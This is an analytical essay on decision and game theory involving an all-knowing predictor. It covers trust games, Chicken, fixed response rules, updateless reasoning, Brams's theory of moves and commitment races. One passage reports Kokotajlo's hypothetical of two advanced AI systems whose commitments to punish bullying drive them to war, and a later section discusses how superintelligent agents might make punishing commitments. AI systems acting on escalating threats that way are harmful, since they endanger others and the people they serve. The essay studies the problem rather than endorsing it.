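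The post argues that causal decision theory doesn't really recommend indecision in the third row. A player who is undecided there knows she will die, so anything else looks better. But if she were sure she would buy the coin, she would think going straight to Aleppo gave her the same chance for free, so no choice is stable. The post suggests that the theory may then give no recommendation, or may need an extra rule, and notes that buying the coin is at least the best of the unstable options.

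Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of shots by predicting their direction, and the kicker has a gadget that will randomise his shot but leave him with a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches until the kick, the kicker should use the gadget. If the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget is useless. Lu thinks Death is like the second goalkeeper.

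The comparison shows why the timing matters to a causal theorist, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone else. If the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget will score far more often than those who don't. Lu accepts that causal theorists would do badly in Ahmed's case if it were possible, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

The coin helps the player if Death knows only its odds, but is a waste of $1 if Death knows how it will land. This is true whether Death chose to look or has always known.

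### A trust game in which looking is useless

In the earlier trust game, Omega and the player both gained when Omega could pay to read her act. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows that they may not both gain if Omega reads only the odds. Its example uses slightly different payoffs, again in thousands of dollars and with Omega's listed first.

| | Player is honest | Player cheats |
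|---|---|---|
| Omega trusts her | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Omega walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Omega can pay 2 to learn how likely the player is to be honest. It will trust her if she is certain to be honest, but also if she is 99 percent likely to be, so she may as well cheat occasionally. If she is honest with probability *h*, trusting her gives Omega 20*h* − 100(1 − *h*), or 120*h* − 100. This is at least zero when *h* is at least 100/120, or about 83.3 percent.

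Once Omega has looked, it will still trust her at 83.3 percent, or very slightly above if it needs a reason to prefer trusting her to walking away. She doesn't need to go up to 85 percent (102/120) to cover the 2 Omega spent on looking, because that money is gone whatever Omega does next.

A player who expects Omega to look will therefore choose those odds, and one who expects it to trust her without looking will always cheat. Omega gains nothing from looking in either case, so it is never worth paying 2 to look. If it finds 83.3 percent, trusting her is worth zero on average, and if it finds that she is certain to cheat, it refuses the deal. But Omega can't trust her without looking, so there is no deal and both get nothing.

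If Omega always knows the odds, the deal goes ahead. The player chooses an 83.3 percent chance of being honest, and Omega trusts her. On average, she gets 33.3 and Omega gets zero. She would get only 20 by always being honest. If Omega always knew what she would do, as in the earlier game, each would get 20.

### How partial trust helps

Suppose Omega can also trust the player partially, and the player can't tell partial trust from full trust. In the paper's story, the investor secretly registers the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. The profits are smaller, but the player can steal less.

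| | Player is honest | Player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Omega trusts her fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Omega trusts her partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Omega walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Omega reads her odds, it will trust her fully only if that is at least as good as trusting her partially:

20*h* − 100(1 − *h*) ≥ 10*h* − 25(1 − *h*)

This simplifies to 85*h* ≥ 75, so she must be honest at least 75/85, or about 88.2 percent, of the time. She could still get partial trust with a lower rate, but she would earn much less. At 88.2 percent, full trust gives her 29.4 and Omega 5.9. Omega now has something to gain from finding a player who is honest often enough, so it can be worth paying for a look.

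When looking costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which both sides mix:

- The player usually sets her honesty at 88.2 percent, but 8 percent of the time she plans to cheat for certain. A look then saves Omega 25 in 8 percent of games, which is worth exactly 2.
- Omega looks 9/29 of the time, or about 31 percent, and otherwise trusts her partially without looking. She then expects 17.2 whether she plans to be mostly honest or to cheat.

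Omega gets 3.4 on average. The equilibrium lasts until looking costs about 4.8, when Omega would do as well by walking away.

The table compares the best equilibrium for each kind of Omega, with Omega's average payoff first. If Omega can't look or looking is optional, there is also an equilibrium in which it walks away.

| Omega's power | Without partial trust | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|
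| Can't look | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| May pay 2 to read the odds | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| Always knows the odds | 0, 33.3 | 5.9, 29.4 |
| May pay 2 to read the act | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |
| Always knows the act | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

In these games, Omega does best by always knowing the act, while the player does best if it always knows only the odds.

### When are the odds enough?

As with reading the act, there is probably no quick way to work out for every game whether reading the odds can help both sides, so the paper looks at particular kinds of games.

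When the player sees Omega's move first, the option to read her odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than every equilibrium of the original game. This theorem assumes that she never chooses a reply when another would be better for both. She can plan to treat Omega harshly after every move except the one she wants, and only just well enough after that one. Omega then gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself, so it won't give up any of its payoff to read her odds. She can put the same pressure on an Omega that always knows her odds. Partial trust therefore has to be secret, because if the player could recognise it, she could always cheat when she saw it, and it would no longer be a good alternative to full trust.

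In games with several levels of trust, reading the player's odds can help both sides if she can't see how far Omega trusts her and some lower level of trust offers a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss. In the example, the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. The player's reward for honesty under full trust must also be high enough that she won't settle for less trust and cheat more often. An Omega that chooses when to look can then gain if it gives up little enough of its payoff to do so, and one that always knows the odds gains without giving up anything.

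**Games that need both trust and coordination.** Suppose Omega and the player must independently turn up for the same one of two ventures before they can do business. Honest business gives each 20, but if the player cheats, Omega loses 99 and the player gets 40. If Omega walks out after they meet, the player loses 99 and Omega gets 9 in one venture and 10 in the other. If Omega doesn't look, both stay at home and get 1, because the player would cheat if trusted, so Omega would walk out.

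If reading the player's odds only slightly reduces Omega's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which the player usually goes to the venture Omega prefers but sometimes goes to her own favourite. Omega sometimes reads the odds and otherwise goes to its own favourite. Both do better than they would by staying at home. If Omega always knows the odds, the player can choose her favourite every time, and Omega will follow her and get 9.

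Reading only the odds doesn't solve Omega's problem in Chicken. If Omega always knows the odds, the player can still win by making it certain that she will go straight. But if looking is optional and reduces Omega's payoff even slightly, every equilibrium of the original game remains, including the mixed one, because Omega won't accept that loss to confirm odds it already expects.

In games that need privacy, both sides can also do better if Omega reads the odds rather than the act. In the earlier password game, the player can safely accept the deal if a machine chooses the password at random and Omega can see only the odds, even if Omega always knows them.

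The paper combines this kind of password with the partial-trust game and lets the player refuse to take part. If Omega can read acts, the player refuses, which leaves both worse off than if Omega had walked away. If Omega can read only odds, and looking reduces its payoff by a small enough amount, they can do business and both gain.

The password is safe only while Omega can't read it from somewhere else. If the player memorises it and Omega reads her mind again, Omega's chance of guessing it will be 100 percent, so she should leave it in the machine.

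## Can a being that always knows protect itself in another way?

An Omega that always knows what the player will do can't refuse to look, but it can refuse to act on what it knows. It loses at Chicken because the player expects it to make its best response to whatever it foresees. If we leave out rules that involve chance, that is only one of four response rules it could follow:

| Omega's response rule | What the player does | Omega's payoff | Player's payoff |
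|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best response | Goes straight | −1 | 1 |
| Always swerve | Goes straight | −1 | 1 |
| Copy the player's move | Swerves | 0 | 0 |
| Always go straight | Swerves | 1 | −1 |

Omega has the same foreknowledge in every row, but it does best by always going straight. Even copying the player's move is better for it than making its best response. Omega can copy the player only because it knows her move, since two ordinary drivers who choose at the same moment can't copy each other.

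Rules that ignore the prediction also help Omega in the other games where foreknowledge was a handicap. The table assumes that the player knows Omega's rule and believes Omega will follow it.

| Game | Omega's payoff from best responses | Rule that ignores the prediction | Omega's payoff from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −1 | Go straight | 1 |
| Concert or football match | 3 | Go to the match | 4 |
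| Commitment game | 1 | Choose down | 2 |
| Two firms | 2 | Make a normal amount | 6 |
| Business with a password | 0 | Leave the account alone | 100 |
| Matching game the player can refuse | 0 | Choose at random | 2 |

In the password game, Omega still knows the password, but the player can safely accept the deal if Omega is bound not to use the password. Foreknowledge is harmful in these games only when Omega decides case by case what to do with it and the player relies on that. But in the trust game, Omega should use what it knows, because trusting only honest players makes players honest.

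### A threat that Omega may have to carry out

Even if Omega has a rule of always going straight, some players may go straight too, perhaps because they haven't heard of the rule or don't believe it. Omega then foresees a crash, and keeping to its rule gives it −10 when giving way would give it −1. The player can work this out too, and she should go straight if she is confident enough that Omega will give way.

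Omega can reduce its expected loss from the threat by carrying it out only with some probability. Suppose it always goes straight against a player who swerves, but goes straight only 20 percent of the time against a player who goes straight. The player's expected payoff from going straight is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, slightly worse than the −1 she gets by swerving, so she should swerve, just as she would if a crash were certain.

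If she goes straight anyway, Omega loses 2.8 on average under the gentler rule instead of 10. If 5 percent of players are reckless and go straight whatever the rule is, and everyone else responds sensibly, Omega averages 0.45 by always going straight and 0.81 with the gentler rule. Compared with making best responses, always going straight is better if fewer than 18 percent of players are reckless, and the gentler rule is better if fewer than about 53 percent are. An ordinary driver couldn't use the gentler rule, because he wouldn't know which players to spare.

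However, the gentler rule is harder to verify. A player can see a locked steering wheel, but she can't easily check that Omega will crash into one reckless driver in five.

### Choosing a rule without using the prediction

In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its response rule before taking its information into account. This gives Omega a reason to keep to its rule even when it foresees a crash. Similarly, an updateless agent pays the $100 in counterfactual mugging even after learning that it has lost the coin toss.

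Despite the word "before", the theory doesn't require that Omega was ever ignorant, so it doesn't exclude a being that has always known everything. Omega only has to ask which rule would serve it best across all the players it might have faced, leaving aside what it knows about this one. If Hunt is right that intentions need no beginning, Omega could always have had the rule.

However, a rule protects Omega only if the player's choice depends on it. This may explain why an updateless agent got only $1 in the number game after the human wrote 9. If the human has heard only that the agent is a powerful predictor, and will write 9 whatever rule it follows, then the agent's best rule includes answering 9 with 1. To do better, the agent would have to be known for refusing such small shares.

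DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers it a big assumption that an agent could reason updatelessly in a critical negotiation and also convince others that it was doing so. Honesty would help Omega convince others, because if it always keeps its word, it can announce its rule.

It is still strange for an always-knowing being to make threats. An ordinary driver who locks his wheel hopes that the other driver will swerve, but Omega could never have hoped for that if it has always known that this player will go straight. Its threat was bound to fail against her, and it keeps to the rule only because of what the rule achieves with other players, or would have achieved. If Omega cares only about this game and reasons from everything it knows, it will swerve.

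### Letting both sides keep moving

Brams's solution changes the rules of the game but not how Omega reasons. The first choices only set a starting position. One side may then switch its move, the other may switch in reply, and they continue taking turns until one prefers to stay put. Only the final position counts. Brams later developed this idea into his theory of moves. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, describes the theory's method as backward induction, or working out the last move first and reasoning back to the beginning.

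In Chicken, each side ranks winning as 4, both swerving as 3, losing as 2 and crashing as 1. Suppose that both sides start by swerving and Omega is thinking of going straight:

1. Omega goes straight, which gives it 4 and the player 2.
2. The player goes straight too, and both are at 1.
3. Omega swerves, because 2 is better than 1.
4. The player now has 4 and stays where she is.

The player will make the second move because she can see that the third will follow. Omega can see this too, so it keeps swerving and stays at 3, since going straight would leave it with 2. The player has the same reason not to go straight. Brams therefore counts both sides swerving as a stable outcome, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium when each side moves only once.

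The player's trick no longer works under these rules. If she starts by going straight and Omega swerves, Omega can then switch to going straight, and she will swerve to get out of the crash. Whatever Omega does first, she does at least as well by starting with a swerve as by starting straight. The same is true of Omega, so both start by swerving and neither changes course. Omega gets 0 instead of −1, and its foreknowledge makes no difference because its best opening move doesn't depend on hers.

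The obvious weakness is that the drivers pass through a crash unharmed. Real drivers can't crash, reconsider and back out. Brams's rules suit conflicts in which both sides can bear a bad situation for a while before one gives way, such as a strike. Even then, the theory leaves out the losses from each day of the strike.

The result is also less clear-cut in the other vulnerable games. If Omega and the player are both at the concert, Omega can leave for the match, and she will prefer to follow. If they are both at the match, she can do the same to Omega. Under Brams's rules, each side does best to start at the other's favourite event. Whoever moves first then gets its own favourite, so if Omega wins this game, it is because of its speed. Brams calls a game "fair" if both sides give the same rank to the outcome that the stronger or quicker player can bring about. Chicken meets that standard,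 but the game of the concert and the match doesn't.

Brams also identified a second paradox of omniscience, which affects six games. His section on it has the title "Moves May Provide No Resolution".

### Does omnipotence help?

Brams then gives the being another power, omnipotence, which he defines more narrowly than usual. *Moving power* (Brams, 2011) describes it as an asymmetry that lets one player continue moving when the other has to stop. Omnipotence in the usual sense, the ability to do anything, would also let the being walk away from a crash unharmed.

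Being able to move last isn't necessarily an advantage in Chicken. If the player's final move is to go straight, Omega's best reply is to swerve, which makes it the follower again. The power is more useful if the player has to stop when both are going straight and only she can prevent the crash. Its value therefore depends on when the rules make her stop, and Brams asks whether moving power has a paradox of its own.

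More generally, Brams's results suggest that extra power often achieves little. Of the 78 games he studied, 57 have no outcome that both sides like best, and in 31 of those 57 he found that none of the kinds of power he considered was effective. In his later work he also weakened the being. *Playing with God*, Open's review of one of his later books, quotes him as saying that the being's omniscience and omnipotence "are not absolute".

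Jordan's *Game theory and omniscience* argues that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", in which each side chooses once and a table gives the result. This seems right about Brams's solution, which adds countermoves and so changes the game. Showing that Omega does well in the new game doesn't show that Omega does well in the original. Brams more or less concedes this when he writes that "new rules of the game may save him".

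Jordan adds that other divine properties, such as kindness, can also be a liability in such games. If the player knew that Omega would never let her come to harm, she could go straight even if it had no foreknowledge. But Jordan also describes cases in which omniscience is an advantage. When people try to produce the best outcome for each other, they can end up with something worse for everyone, as when two friends each give up the evening they wanted in order to please the other. An omniscient player wouldn't make this mistake.

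A fixed response rule is less vulnerable to Jordan's objection than extra moves are, because both sides still choose once from the same table and Omega still knows everything. The rule drops only the assumption that Omega makes its best response. Someone who considers that assumption part of being rational will think the paradox remains, while someone who accepts updateless reasoning will think Omega was never forced to lose.

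### Refusing to play, or changing the payoffs

Omega could also decline to play. Suppose that refusing gives both sides 0. Omega will refuse if it foresees the player going straight, since 0 is better than −1. The player therefore plans to go straight, which gets her 0, because if she planned to swerve, Omega would play and beat her. The game never happens, and Omega avoids the loss.

This works only if refusing is less embarrassing than swerving. Between two drivers who have publicly challenged each other, refusing to turn up may be another way to lose. Refusing also doesn't help when the follower still gets something worth having, as in the number game, where the agent would give up its only dollar.

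Omega can protect itself more effectively by changing its own payoffs. For example, it could sign a contract, in view of the player, to give away something worth 10 points if it swerves. If the player goes straight, Omega then gets −11 for swerving and −10 for crashing. If she swerves, Omega also does better by going straight, so it will go straight whatever she does. She therefore swerves, and Omega gets 1 without giving anything away.

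The contract has the same effect as a rule of always going straight, but it is more credible because it doesn't require Omega to act against its interests when the time comes. With the contract in place, even an Omega that decides case by case would go straight.

Omega might instead hand the steering wheel to a driver who knows nothing about the player, and give up any means of taking the wheel back or sending him instructions. The two drivers would then be playing ordinary Chicken, which either could win. This is the closest an always-knowing being can come to openly refusing to read the player's mind. As with the contract, this protects Omega only if the player knows about it before she decides.

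### Does deciding not to look require a prediction?

If Omega can choose when to read minds, it can protect itself more simply by not reading someone's mind. But it may need to know something about what it would see before it can sensibly decide not to look.

Omega could openly decide not to look at anyone in games of Chicken where the players have heard of its power, because people who expect to face a mind-reader tend to go straight. To decide this, it would need to know the payoffs and its own reputation, but not what this particular player will do. If it instead chose not to look because this player is going straight, it would already have made the prediction it meant to avoid.

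Such a general policy can't make exceptions for reckless drivers, because Omega would have to identify them first. It could do so by visible signs. If the player is drunk and shouting that she will never swerve, Omega may reasonably put the chance that she will go straight above 10 percent, and then it should swerve. This doesn't restore the player's guaranteed win, because Omega is making only a partial prediction, as an ordinary driver with good judgement would.

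Another difficulty is that Omega can still think with the brain scanner off. The post *acausal normalcy* argues that simulating each other isn't the most efficient way for agents to reach agreements without communicating. A simulation of the player has to include her thoughts about Omega, which may include her thoughts about Omega's simulation of her, and so on without end. An argument or a formal proof about her can avoid this regress. In Chicken, the argument that a player should go straight against an always-knowing Omega takes only three steps, and a being of modest intelligence could follow it.

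But that argument shows only that she will go straight *if* she expects Omega to foresee her move and respond to it. A similar argument shows that she will swerve if she expects Omega to go straight without looking. Omega then knows her response rule. The player in the original paradox wins because she knows Omega's response rule, and an Omega that knows hers can choose what to let her see, such as a scanner in pieces.

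Omega gets into trouble when it uses its knowledge of how the other player would respond to work out what she will do, and then adapts its own move to hers. It can avoid this by choosing its own move before working out hers. The exception is a player whose choice doesn't depend on Omega at all, like the driver with the rock on the accelerator. If Omega knows how she would respond, it already knows what she will do. Not looking has no strategic benefit against her, and it may cause a crash that looking would have prevented.

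### Commitment races

If the way to win is to settle one's own move before learning the other side's, both sides will want to do it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can go wrong when agents care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how a situation arose. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

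"First" here refers to the order in which an agent learns things, not to clock time. According to Kokotajlo, each agent learns about the other along its own timeline, and at each point it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. This explains why an always-knowing Omega is at a disadvantage. It knows the player's commitment at every point on its timeline, so if it gives way to what it knows, she is always first. An optional predictor doesn't know her commitment until it looks.

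The danger is that both sides commit in ignorance of each other. Suppose two ordinary drivers can each secretly lock their steering wheel, and the locks become visible when the cars start. A driver who hasn't locked the wheel then gives way to one who has. If neither has locked it, they play ordinary Chicken and expect −0.1 each. Let *k* be the chance that the other driver has locked the wheel. The expected payoffs are:

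- locking: (1 − *k*) × 1 + *k* × (−10) = 1 − 11*k*
- not locking: (1 − *k*) × (−0.1) + *k* × (−1) = −0.1 − 0.9*k*

Locking is better when *k* is below 1.1/10.1, or about 11 percent. In one equilibrium, each driver locks the wheel with exactly that probability and expects a payoff of about −0.2, which is twice the average loss without locks.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, so when they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents have a reason to commit early, while they can still influence others, although they would all benefit if everyone took more time to think.

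Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. DiGiovanni points out that if two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are in effect back to playing simultaneous Chicken. Each has a reason to be aggressive if it expects the other to yield, and their expectations may not match. A fixed response rule therefore protects Omega from a player who adapts to it, but not from one who has a fixed rule of her own.

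A common suggestion is to commit only to fair demands. DiGiovanni objects that this avoids conflict only if the other side does the same, and the other side may have reasoned that most opponents will give in to a large demand. Yudkowsky proposed a way to limit the damage when the two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side starts from the split it thinks fair, say 100 points each, and will also accept a series of worse ones, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Eventually the two lists should meet. Since each concession also leaves the other side with less, nobody gains by starting with a greedy idea of fairness.

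DiGiovanni replies that a greedy agent might refuse to take part. If it is confident that its opponent will back down from a real fight, it won't want a procedure that makes fighting less likely, because the opponent could then demand more at less risk. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

### Is there really a hurry?

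*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that the race to commit is less urgent than it seems. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. An agent only needs to commit before it simulates the other side and sees the other's commitment. Until then it can think as long as it likes, provided it doesn't become too complicated for others to simulate. On this view, a predictor that can choose when to read minds should decide what it will insist on before it looks.

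Two such agents might still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes commitments that fail gradually. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each starts with 50 percent and destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent. It then destroys another half a percent of the pie, from the other's share, for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, and both sides end up with 47 percent. In the number game, demands that exceeded the total by the same margin would leave both with nothing.

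The method depends on the two sides making nearly compatible demands. If both insisted on 60 percent and punished each other at the same rate, each would end up with only 20 percent. If both insisted on about 67 percent, each would end up with nothing.

The post's author soon worried that an agent working out its own commitment might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, which would count as looking. A few days later the author pointed out a "potentially fatal flaw". If everyone makes an exception for opponents who committed themselves without knowing about the exception, stubborn agents who never thought about the matter will win, and the advantage of committing early returns. The exception seems sensible because giving way to these opponents avoids a crash, and it can't encourage them to commit if they don't know about it.

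A commenter suggested that when someone turns herself into a rock, others should punish her for that decision by refusing to give way to the rock. The commenter added that if many rocks are former negotiators in disguise, people will become suspicious of all rocks and the disguise will stop working. The author thought this might be right but was unsure, because it requires the person's decision to depend on how others would respond, even if she is too simple to simulate them.

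The author's exception is more practical for an always-knowing Omega, which can tell players who have never heard of its rule from those who deliberately ignore it. Omega could swerve for the uninformed players and go straight against the others. The exception would also give players a reason to avoid learning about the rule, but Omega would know who had done this and could treat it as defiance.
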